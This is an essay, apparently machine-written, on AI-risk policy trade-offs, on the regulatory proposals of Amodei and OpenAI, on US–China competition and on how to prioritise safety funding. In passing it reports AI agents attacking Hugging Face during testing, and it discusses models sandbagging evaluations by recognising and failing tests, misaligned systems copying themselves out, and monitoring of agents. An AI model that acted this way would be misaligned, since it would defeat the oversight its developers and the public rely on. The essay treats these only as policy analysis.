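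The rival can make the same calculation about itself, and if both hurry, the benefit cancels out and the extra risk remains. One side may be more trustworthy, but each side will usually believe that it is the more trustworthy one.

Fear of terrorists, unlike fear of rivals, gives no reason to race. An extremist group is very unlikely to build a frontier model of its own, and faster progress gives it better tools to steal or download. Even if they disagree about speed, people who fear rivals and people who fear loss of control can agree on many other policies, including audits, licences and protection against jailbreaks.

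### Few guarded models or many open ones

Someone who puts criminal misuse first will want a few closed models, run by companies that can refuse requests and ban users. But this could let a company or government cut people off from the technology, so someone who fears concentrated power will want many developers and published weights instead.

OpenAI takes a position between these. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman warned against a few companies or countries holding the power of advanced AI. In its November post, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI called for "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed". A government could still pressure every supplier if the competition were among closed models.

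Another compromise is to restrict only the strongest models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed keeping open-source projects below a significant capability threshold free of licences and audits. But open models keep improving and will eventually reach a fixed threshold. Regulators must then either restrict them or raise the threshold, and raising it is safe only if defences have improved in the meantime.

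Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. A company can withdraw a closed model after discovering a dangerous ability in it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. People who fear loss of control therefore have a reason to oppose open weights, although some also value open models because independent researchers can study them.

Another weakness of a national limit is that if the United States forbade its own companies to publish their strongest models, people could still download Chinese ones. The limit would delay criminals only for as long as foreign open-weight models lagged behind American closed ones.

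### Eight measures compared

The entries below are judgements about likely effects, since nobody has measured most of them.

| Measure | Helps against | Does little about | Could worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Criminal misuse and loss of control, by finding dangerous abilities and faults early | Gradual dependence, which a safe, obedient model can also cause | Concentrated power, if only large companies can afford the tests |
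| Security of model weights | Criminal misuse and loss of control, by making it harder for thieves or AI agents to copy a model | Everyday harms, which mostly come from authorised use | Concentrated power, if secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing what a company builds |
| Export controls on chips | Domination by a rival state, by slowing its progress; loss of control, if the leader uses its lead to be careful | Crime committed with models that are already available | War, if the state without chips fears permanent weakness |
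| Limits on open weights | Criminal misuse, because companies can refuse requests and close accounts | War, because armed forces can build or buy their own models | Concentrated power, because more people depend on a few suppliers |
| Pacing | Loss of control and gradual dependence, by giving people time to find faults and adapt | Everyday harms from systems already in use | Domination by a rival, if only careful developers slow down |
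| International agreement | War and loss of control, by giving each side less reason to hurry | Ordinary fraud, which needs no frontier model | Concentrated power, if the states that sign use it to keep others out |
| Biological and cyber defences | Criminal misuse, whichever model the attacker uses; attacks by uncontrolled AI agents | Coups and gradual dependence, which need no outside attack | War, if a state uses the flaws it finds to attack others |
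| Limits on government use | Concentrated power, by restricting surveillance; war, by keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions | Criminal misuse, because criminals ignore such limits | Domination by a rival, if the rival accepts no limits |

Racing has no column of its own because it is mainly a risk factor. Pacing and international agreements reduce it directly, which lowers the other risks.

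### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published separate proposals for controlling the most advanced AI. Amodei asked the US Congress for a law based on five principles. The law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication.

His plan, aimed mainly at loss of control, would require companies to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security when they began to train it or use it internally, and again when they released it. They would also have to report serious incidents. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) had asked for similar rules in October, because the summer's attacks happened during research and testing. A law covering only public releases would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

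Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if they found the risk unacceptable. These measures address both criminal misuse and loss of control.

Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with employee-level access, much as supervisors do in large banks. They might also reduce the risk of concentrated power by making a secret loyalty harder to hide.

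The waiting period is the most unusual part of the plan. For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve later frontier models, except for safety work. This is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors faster than people can check them. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

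If each generation of AI had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be only about four generations a year, however fast the AI worked. A 60-day wait would allow six. Either wait would rule out the runaway growth that Ord studied, but a single generation might still bring a dangerous leap. A company could also avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count as "much more capable".

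Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). By the same arithmetic, that would allow up to 26 generations a year, so for now it tests the procedure more than it limits speed.

Under Amodei's last principle, pacing, an agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of any model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. He suggests CAISSI, the US government's AI safety body, as a possible agency, but proposes no figures for the thresholds. He prefers them to a cap on computing power, which is easier to check but misses models that become more capable through better methods. Thresholds address the danger more directly, but they depend on tests that a model might recognise and deliberately fail.

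The five principles do little about job losses, or about a government that turns AI against its own citizens. Amodei treated taxes, the economy and the balance of power between state and society as separate policy areas in an earlier essay, which Anthropic published alongside a policy framework on job displacement. Someone who ranks gradual dependence or a government coup first would therefore want much that his proposed law leaves out.

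### Is the plan strong enough?

Some critics who fear loss of control consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI as saying that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They feared that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

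Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. A ban follows naturally from the belief that no known method can make superintelligence safe. Amodei, who expects careful engineering to make it safe, rejects a halt.

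Anthropic's lobbying has also given critics a reason to doubt the essay. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, describes a draft bill the company showed members of Congress in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would have overridden some state AI laws.

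Amodei's essay sets a much lower bar for intervention, since a regulator could block a model for lacking safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. Before the July attack, a regulator would probably have struggled to prove that OpenAI's agents were about to cause $1 billion in damage, but could have shown much more easily that the company had failed to isolate them. Amodei also writes that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

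Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI praised the essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. He suggested that someone write the bill the essay describes and ask the company to support it. The new Congress offers an opportunity to do so. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though Trump may resist.

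### Promises without an enforcer

In OpenAI's proposal, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for the adjustable limits on superintelligence described earlier, with safeguards demonstrated at each threshold. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal mainly addresses loss of control, along with the danger that people will hand over decisions they no longer understand.

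Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what the penalty for a breach would be. OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in 2023. It expected the world would eventually need an international authority, similar to the nuclear inspectorate, that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. It also raised the possibility of limiting how much frontier capabilities could grow each year.

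OpenAI says shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. The standards can do this only if the careless companies follow them. An informal agreement may still be useful, because companies could adopt a common measure before Congress passes a law. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, as a step in that direction.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, has the same weakness. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei supported the accord but thinks a law is necessary because one company that abandons its promises could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο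 επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Even if each of the six companies had a 90% chance of keeping its word, and they decided independently, there would be only a 53% chance that all of them would do so.

### Monopoly, antitrust and state power

Safety rules can protect large companies from competition even if nobody intends it. Suppose testing and security cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 50%. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, accuses Amodei of trying to protect the leading American companies from competition. It also suggests that the outside auditors would come from among Anthropic's associates and funders.

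Exempting smaller companies answers much of the objection about cost, but only if the law sets the threshold sensibly. Hot Air quotes a critic who claims that Anthropic's sample legislation would cover any model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what a current frontier model needs. If that's right, the rules would cover many companies far from the frontier. The concern about auditors is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's October draft let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company. A regulator could avoid this by charging all frontier companies a fee and choosing the evaluators itself.

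In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but argue that such rules would not affect the market power of the large technology firms that control cloud computing, search and app stores. They want a new expert agency that would require safety tests, promote competition and protect personal data. This would suit people who put concentrated power or everyday harms first, though a bill with so many aims might take longer to pass.

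Antitrust law creates a different problem, because competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel, and a delay may raise prices whatever its purpose. The exemption that Khan opposes would remove this obstacle. A waiting period set by law would largely avoid it, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need a deal with its rivals.

But a government that can block models also gains power over the companies that make them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. They cite legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A president could use the same power to punish a company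 that refused to help with surveillance.

People who fear a coup therefore have reason to support testing but oppose a regulator who answers only to the president. They might ask for published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. They would also want limits on the government's own use of AI, such as a ban on mass domestic surveillance or a rule that a person must approve any use of nuclear weapons. Such limits are hard to enforce because the government would have to police itself. Courts and legislators need access to its AI systems to notice a breach.

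### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to American limits on AI, and one that Trump has made, is that China would overtake the United States. According to Hot Air, this makes Amodei's plan unworkable. The objection assumes that Chinese companies would keep advancing at about the same speed if American ones slowed down.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, disputes that assumption. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. Besides using distillation, these companies can copy proven methods and buy training materials more cheaply once the materials are no longer new.

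The estimate combines two pieces of research. The research group Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. IFP, an American think tank, started from computing power. The top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months if capabilities grow with computing power as they have in the past. IFP estimated that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months.

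Several of these figures are uncertain. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the American lead, which would put the present gap nearer nine months than seven. IFP had little direct evidence about distillation and relied partly on experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek published. ChinaTalk also suspects that copying is worth more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one way to do it. However, Chinese companies may use their computing power more efficiently than the estimate assumes, though ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect this.

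If the estimate is about right, the effect of a slowdown depends on its form. Suppose American companies finished their models on time but kept each one private for another six months to test it. Chinese companies would wait six months longer for something new to copy, so the real gap might hardly change and could even widen. But the delay would not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, so it would help more against criminal misuse than against a loss of control during development.

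A limit on computing power would slow development itself, but it would reduce the American lead more. ChinaTalk points out that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power, so a company that gives up a large share loses less ground than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. American companies would therefore lose about three months of their lead by giving up half their computing power, and about six and a half by giving up three-quarters, which is roughly the whole lead that remains after copying. This may overstate the loss, because Chinese companies would have less to copy as the gap closed.

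Better protection against copying would change the result again. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects coding models less well, because customers can still see which files a model edits and which commands it runs. If the protection works, the American lead should grow towards 13 months and give American companies more room to be careful. But Chinese companies would then depend less on American releases, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

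ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without waiting for an agreement with China. Its evidence supports moderate limits much better than a long unilateral halt. During a halt, Chinese companies could no longer follow American ones, but they would still have their own researchers and chips, and Beijing might respond by spending far more. The evidence also weakens the case for racing, because when the leader moves faster, its followers do too.

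### Export controls and talks with Beijing

Amodei wants strict export controls to protect the lead while American companies slow down. He asks the United States to block shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to block remote access from China to data centres elsewhere. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills he supports for this purpose: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. New American rules on remote access to chips have already led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, according to Diario TI.

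The controls could lengthen the American lead, because ChinaTalk's 16-fold figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. If losing access to it doubled the American advantage to 32-fold, the lead would grow by about three months on the calculation above. Hot Air objects that the advantage will fade as Chinese companies find other sources of computing power, which is a reason to treat any extra months as temporary.

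Whether export controls reduce the risk of losing control of AI depends on how American companies use the longer lead. Using it to test their models makes everyone safer, but using it to build superintelligence sooner benefits only people who mainly fear a Chinese victory. To also serve people who mainly fear losing control, export controls need to be paired with a law that limits the pace of AI development.

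The controls also make cooperation harder. Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back, and a government that expects to fall permanently behind has more reason to sabotage its rival's projects. The threat of such sabotage is central to mutual assured AI malfunction. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but people who fear a Chinese victory would be reluctant to give up the advantage.

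After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, American officials could use a working channel to explain what had happened before China treated the break-in as a deliberate attack. Such a channel addresses the danger of accidental war but does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

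An agreement on speed would require much more trust or much better inspection. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated pause, or at least a slowdown. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw the company's warnings as a possible business strategy, since it had just filed to sell shares. By November Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a slower pace instead. A slower pace won't be enough for someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly escape control, and anyone who fears a rival will want proof that the rival has slowed down too.

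### What most rankings support

Biological and cyber defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and fixing software flaws, cause the least conflict. They don't require anyone to slow down, so people who want to race can support them. They should also appeal to supporters of open weights, because stronger defences make it safer to publish a capable model.

Protecting the weights of closed models also has wide support. It keeps a model from criminals and foreign spies, and makes it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself elsewhere. It also helps a country preserve its lead in a race, or prevent thieves from undoing a deliberate slowdown. Even a company that takes security seriously may have much to fix. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems. To keep weight protection from concentrating power, companies can secure the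 weights while letting evaluators see how they train and use their models.

Most rankings also support compulsory reporting of serious incidents. Reports would warn other developers of faults like those that led to the Hugging Face attack, and help people harmed by ordinary AI products show what went wrong. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every safety rule. Mowshowitz agrees, though he criticises much of Amodei's strategy. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent everyday harms, but it would achieve little after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue or no court to hear the case.

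Independent testing has almost as much support, provided it covers companies' internal use of their models and neither the companies nor the president controls the testers. It can reveal whether a model helps bomb-makers, behaves deceptively or gives unreliable medical advice. Support drops if testers can do more than report their findings. People who want to race will resist letting a regulator stop a training run, while many who fear loss of control think that testing without this power would leave the most important decision to the companies.

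## How should research effort be divided among the risks?

A donor with $10 million to give, or a researcher choosing a career, wants to know where a little more effort would remove the most risk. The largest risk may not be the best choice, because many people may already be working on it, or nobody may know how to reduce it.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The value of extra effort is the size of a risk multiplied by the share of it that the effort removes. If $10 million would remove one hundredth of a 6% risk, that risk would fall by 0.06 percentage points. If the same money would remove one twentieth of a 3% risk, that risk would fall by 0.15 points. The smaller risk is then the better target, provided the two catastrophes would be equally bad.

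Tractability and neglectedness together determine the share that extra effort removes. The table uses invented figures to show how.

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: size of the risk | 6% | 3% |
| Current yearly spending | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Neglectedness: increase that $10 million represents | 1% | 10% |
| Tractability: share of the risk that each 1% increase removes | 1/100 | 1/200 |
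| Share of the risk that $10 million removes | 1/100 | 1/20 |
| Fall in the risk | 0.06 points | 0.15 points |

The smaller risk is harder to reduce, but so little money goes to it that another $10 million makes a much bigger difference.

Neglectedness is easy to count twice. An expert who says that the next $10 million would achieve a lot has probably already considered how little others are spending. Multiplying that answer by a separate neglectedness score would favour small fields too much.

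### From one winner to a portfolio

The best use of extra money changes as spending grows, because the first grants usually go to the most promising projects. Suppose that doubling the spending on either risk halves what the next $10 million achieves. Once total spending on the smaller risk reaches $250 million, another $10 million would remove 0.06 points from either risk. From then on, four of every five extra dollars should go to the larger risk, which is also more tractable. A donor with $10 million should therefore spend it all on the smaller risk, while a foundation with $500 million should spend $220 million on the smaller risk and $280 million on the larger one.

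The risk management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. On the assumptions above, that rule would be right for total spending if both risks were equally tractable. It is a poor guide to where the next dollar should go, because it doesn't account for what others have already spent.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, calls this idea a "world portfolio". It asks how resources would ideally be divided, then looks for the problems furthest from their ideal share. Each person should choose a single problem, even though the world needs a portfolio, because one person can usually work on only one. But donors need to know what the others are funding. If thirty of them independently gave $10 million each to the smaller risk in the example, they would overshoot the $250 million mark by $150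 million.

### Timing, information, shared benefits and skills

The order in which risks arrive can matter as much as their size. Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic could happen in three years and a loss of control in ten, and a team needs three years to prepare for each. If the team works on epidemics first, it can be ready for both. If it starts with loss of control, it will finish its work on epidemics three years late. But if preparing for loss of control took longer, it could make sense to start with that instead.

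Uncertainty about dates also favours quick projects. If there is a 40% chance that advanced AI arrives before a five-year project is finished and makes it useless, the project has only 60% of its original expected value. A two-year project that achieved two-thirds as much would be slightly better, provided it was sure to finish in time. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a compromise at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety. One team is planning for AI that transforms the world within a few years, while the other teams spread their work across different possible dates.

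Some research is worth funding because it could change the ranking of the risks. Suppose a funder can make ten grants, each of which would remove 0.05 points of risk if spent on loss of control. A grant for biological defence would remove 0.10 points if AI greatly helps novices make pathogens and 0.02 if it doesn't, and the funder considers the two equally likely. Ten grants for biological defence would then remove 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.50 for loss of control. If the funder instead spent one grant on a trial that settled how much AI helps novices, it could use the result to decide where to spend the other nine and remove 0.675 points on average, even though the trial itself reduced no risk. A trial as small as the one by Hong and colleagues might not settle the question.

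A project can also deserve money because it helps with several risks. Suppose better monitoring of AI agents cut the risk of loss of control by 0.05 points and the risk of criminal misuse by 0.03. Its total of 0.08 would beat a project that cut only loss of control, by 0.06, but a funder who considered only loss of control would choose the second project. Harmful side effects should be subtracted from the total. In a survey of AI researchers, one expert worried that learning to forecast new AI abilities could also help people build more dangerous systems.

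A researcher's skills can matter more than which risk is the better target on average. Suppose the average researcher would do twice as much good working on loss of control as on biological defence, but a virologist would be five times as productive in biology. The virologist would then do two and a half times as much good by staying in biology. 80,000 Hours thinks a better fit could sometimes multiply a person's impact by 100, though this is a rough judgement. Funders can also create work that fits scarce skills. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

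### Which research do specialists want?

*Expert Survey* comes closest to applying the framework to technical research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) conducted it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 specialists to rate 105 research areas, and 53 rated at least one.

Respondents rated each area's importance by how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. They rated its tractability by how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, and O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise". The table shows the five highest scores and two areas that respondents considered important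 but hard.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities larger models will gain | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
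| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Testing for cyberattack skills | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 4 |
| Controlling access to models and securing their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

The exact order means very little because there were so few ratings. If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting had given it 4 instead of 5, forecasting would have dropped from first place to third. The preference for measurement is better supported, since nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. Research on agents that interact with one another also ranked highly, more than a year before OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face.

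The survey does not settle whether misuse or loss of control should come first, because the leading research areas help with both. Its threshold of 100 deaths puts a serious accident in the same category as human extinction. A score of 4 for agreement doesn't mean that a project would remove twice as much risk as one that scored 2, so the products of these scores can't replace the percentages in the earlier example.

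The low scores for security work may partly reflect the size of the grant. If it costs $100 million to protect a company's models against a determined state, the first $10 million may achieve almost nothing. The return on each extra dollar would then rise before it fell, and a funder that split its money evenly among ten areas would never spend enough on security for the work to be effective. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for this kind of work.

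O'Brien and colleagues also left out governance, so the survey can't show whether $10 million would do more good if spent on laboratory research or on talks between governments. Of the 43 respondents who described their backgrounds, 84% worked mainly in AI or computer science, so diplomats might have answered very differently.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks the problems

80,000 Hours compares a wider range of problems. It has ranked AI risk first since 2016, but its main article on the subject used to deal mostly with misalignment, according to *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). In June 2025 the organisation moved to a single ranking and added AI-enabled power grabs.

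80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* places loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics nearly level at the top. It adds that the right person might do even more good by working on a newer problem, such as gradual disempowerment. It ranks war between great powers lower. Racing has no entry of its own, although the entry on war warns of arms races.

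Concentrated power ranks high partly because few people work on it. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, but only tens work on concentrated power. If that second group has 30 people, ten more would increase it by a third, compared with 1% for the first group. The ten would do more good on concentrated power even if it were a thirtieth as large a risk, provided the two problems were equally tractable.

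But a field can also be small because nobody knows what to do. Even with good ideas, a small field can't use much money quickly. Employing 30 people at $250,000 each costs $7.5 million a year, so a $50 million gift would cover more than six years' payroll. The first grants might do the most good by paying to train people.

80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that some of its list is in the wrong order. The order also depends on the organisation's views that future generations matter and that AI could soon transform the world. If both views were wrong, factory farming and global health would move up. If only the concern for future generations were dropped, it thinks AI and biological risks would plausibly still come first, because they threaten people alive today.

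The list is not independent of the funders, either. 80,000 Hours says it draws mainly on researchers and advisers in AI, existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and it names Coefficient Giving among them. Agreement between 80,000 Hours and the largest donor is therefore weaker evidence than two separate judgements would be.

### Where do the money and people go?

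Philanthropic spending on AI safety is growing fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders whose estimated spending adds up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Some of the money may be counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so a mistake in its ranking of the risks could distort the whole field.

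The clearest comparison by topic is between AI safety and biosecurity.

| Funder | Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | About $29 million | About $2.6 million |

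Coefficient Giving gave AI safety five to six times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 2025, while both budgets doubled. The foundation's 2026 figures overstate how much its grantees will spend this year, because some grants cover several years, including $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. The biosecurity money also pays for work on pandemics unrelated to AI.

The figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund come from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis of the websites of 89 organisations the fund supported. The analysis estimates that only about $160,000 went to other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, and suggests that such work used to be a larger part of the fund's giving. This is a sign that AI is displacing work on war among some donors, but one fund is too small a sample to establish it.

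Nobody seems to have published a good breakdown of AI safety funding by risk. A grant for testing AI agents might help with misuse, loss of control or both, and funders' categories don't separate the two. The OpenAI Foundation, projected in the bulletin to give about $250 million in 2026, puts biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people under one heading. There are also no reliable totals for work on racing or gradual disempowerment, and AI companies don't publish comparable figures for their own safety research.

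Staff figures are no better. 80,000 Hours bases its figure of 1,000 on a 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, so the figure seems to include people who work on policy or advocacy. Such a count can also miss university researchers who do relevant work but call it something else. Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours says fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks of all kinds.

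Estimates of neglectedness can vary greatly depending on which spending is counted. For pandemics, 80,000 Hours cites about $130 billion of global spending in 2024 on preventing and limiting outbreaks. It thinks less than $10 billion of this goes towards preventing the worst pandemics, and probably under $100 million goes to the methods it considers most effective against them. Another $10 million would therefore increase spending by less than 0.01% under the broadest definition and by more than 10% under the narrowest.

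Money may no longer be the main shortage. In early 2025, five respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey named a lack of funding for talented people as the main obstacle to better tests of dangerous abilities. By late 2026, Coefficient Giving said its main constraint was its own lack of staff, and that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. A researcher's choice of topic may therefore matter more now than a small donor's choice of what to fund.

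### How far can the framework be trusted?

Tractability is the framework's weakest input because people mostly guess at it. In the first example, spending $10 million on the smaller risk does more good if it removes one twentieth of that risk. If it removes one fiftieth, the two options are equal, and if it removes one hundredth, spending the money on the larger risk does twice as much good. Experts could easily disagree by more than that about research nobody has tried. The Delphi panel's mitigation scenario is only weak evidence of tractability, because the panel didn't judge specific measures.

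Supporting several good projects on each leading risk makes more sense than calculating an exact split from guesses this rough. Funders could improve the guesses by asking grantees to predict their results and checking the predictions later. Funders would then know which projects met their technical goals, but not how much those projects reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

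Treating each risk separately can also mislead, because one kind of work may depend on another. Suppose a safety technique would remove 10% of the risk of losing control if every company used it, but only 20% of the industry does, so it removes 2%. One grant could improve the technique so that it would remove 20% if everyone used it, and another could persuade a further 20% of the industry to adopt it. Two grants of either kind would raise the reduction to 6%, but one of each would raise it to 8%. Work to slow a race can similarly make safety research more valuable, because companies under less pressure are more likely to use the results.

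Comparisons are hardest for racing and war, where money mostly pays for politics and diplomacy. Ten million dollars can employ 20 people for two years at $250,000 a year each. Twenty engineers could build a monitoring tool that a single company could start using, but even an excellent treaty drafted by 20 negotiators would make no difference if governments refused to sign it. Political spending can also provoke opponents to spend more, which laboratory projects rarely do.

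However, some work on racing is technical. The funder bulletin reports that Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants certificates for data centres, speed limits on AI and off-switches. Engineers would have to design the switches and find ways to check that data centres obeyed the limits. This research may achieve nothing for years, but if two governments suddenly became willing to negotiate after a serious accident, they would need inspection methods that already worked.
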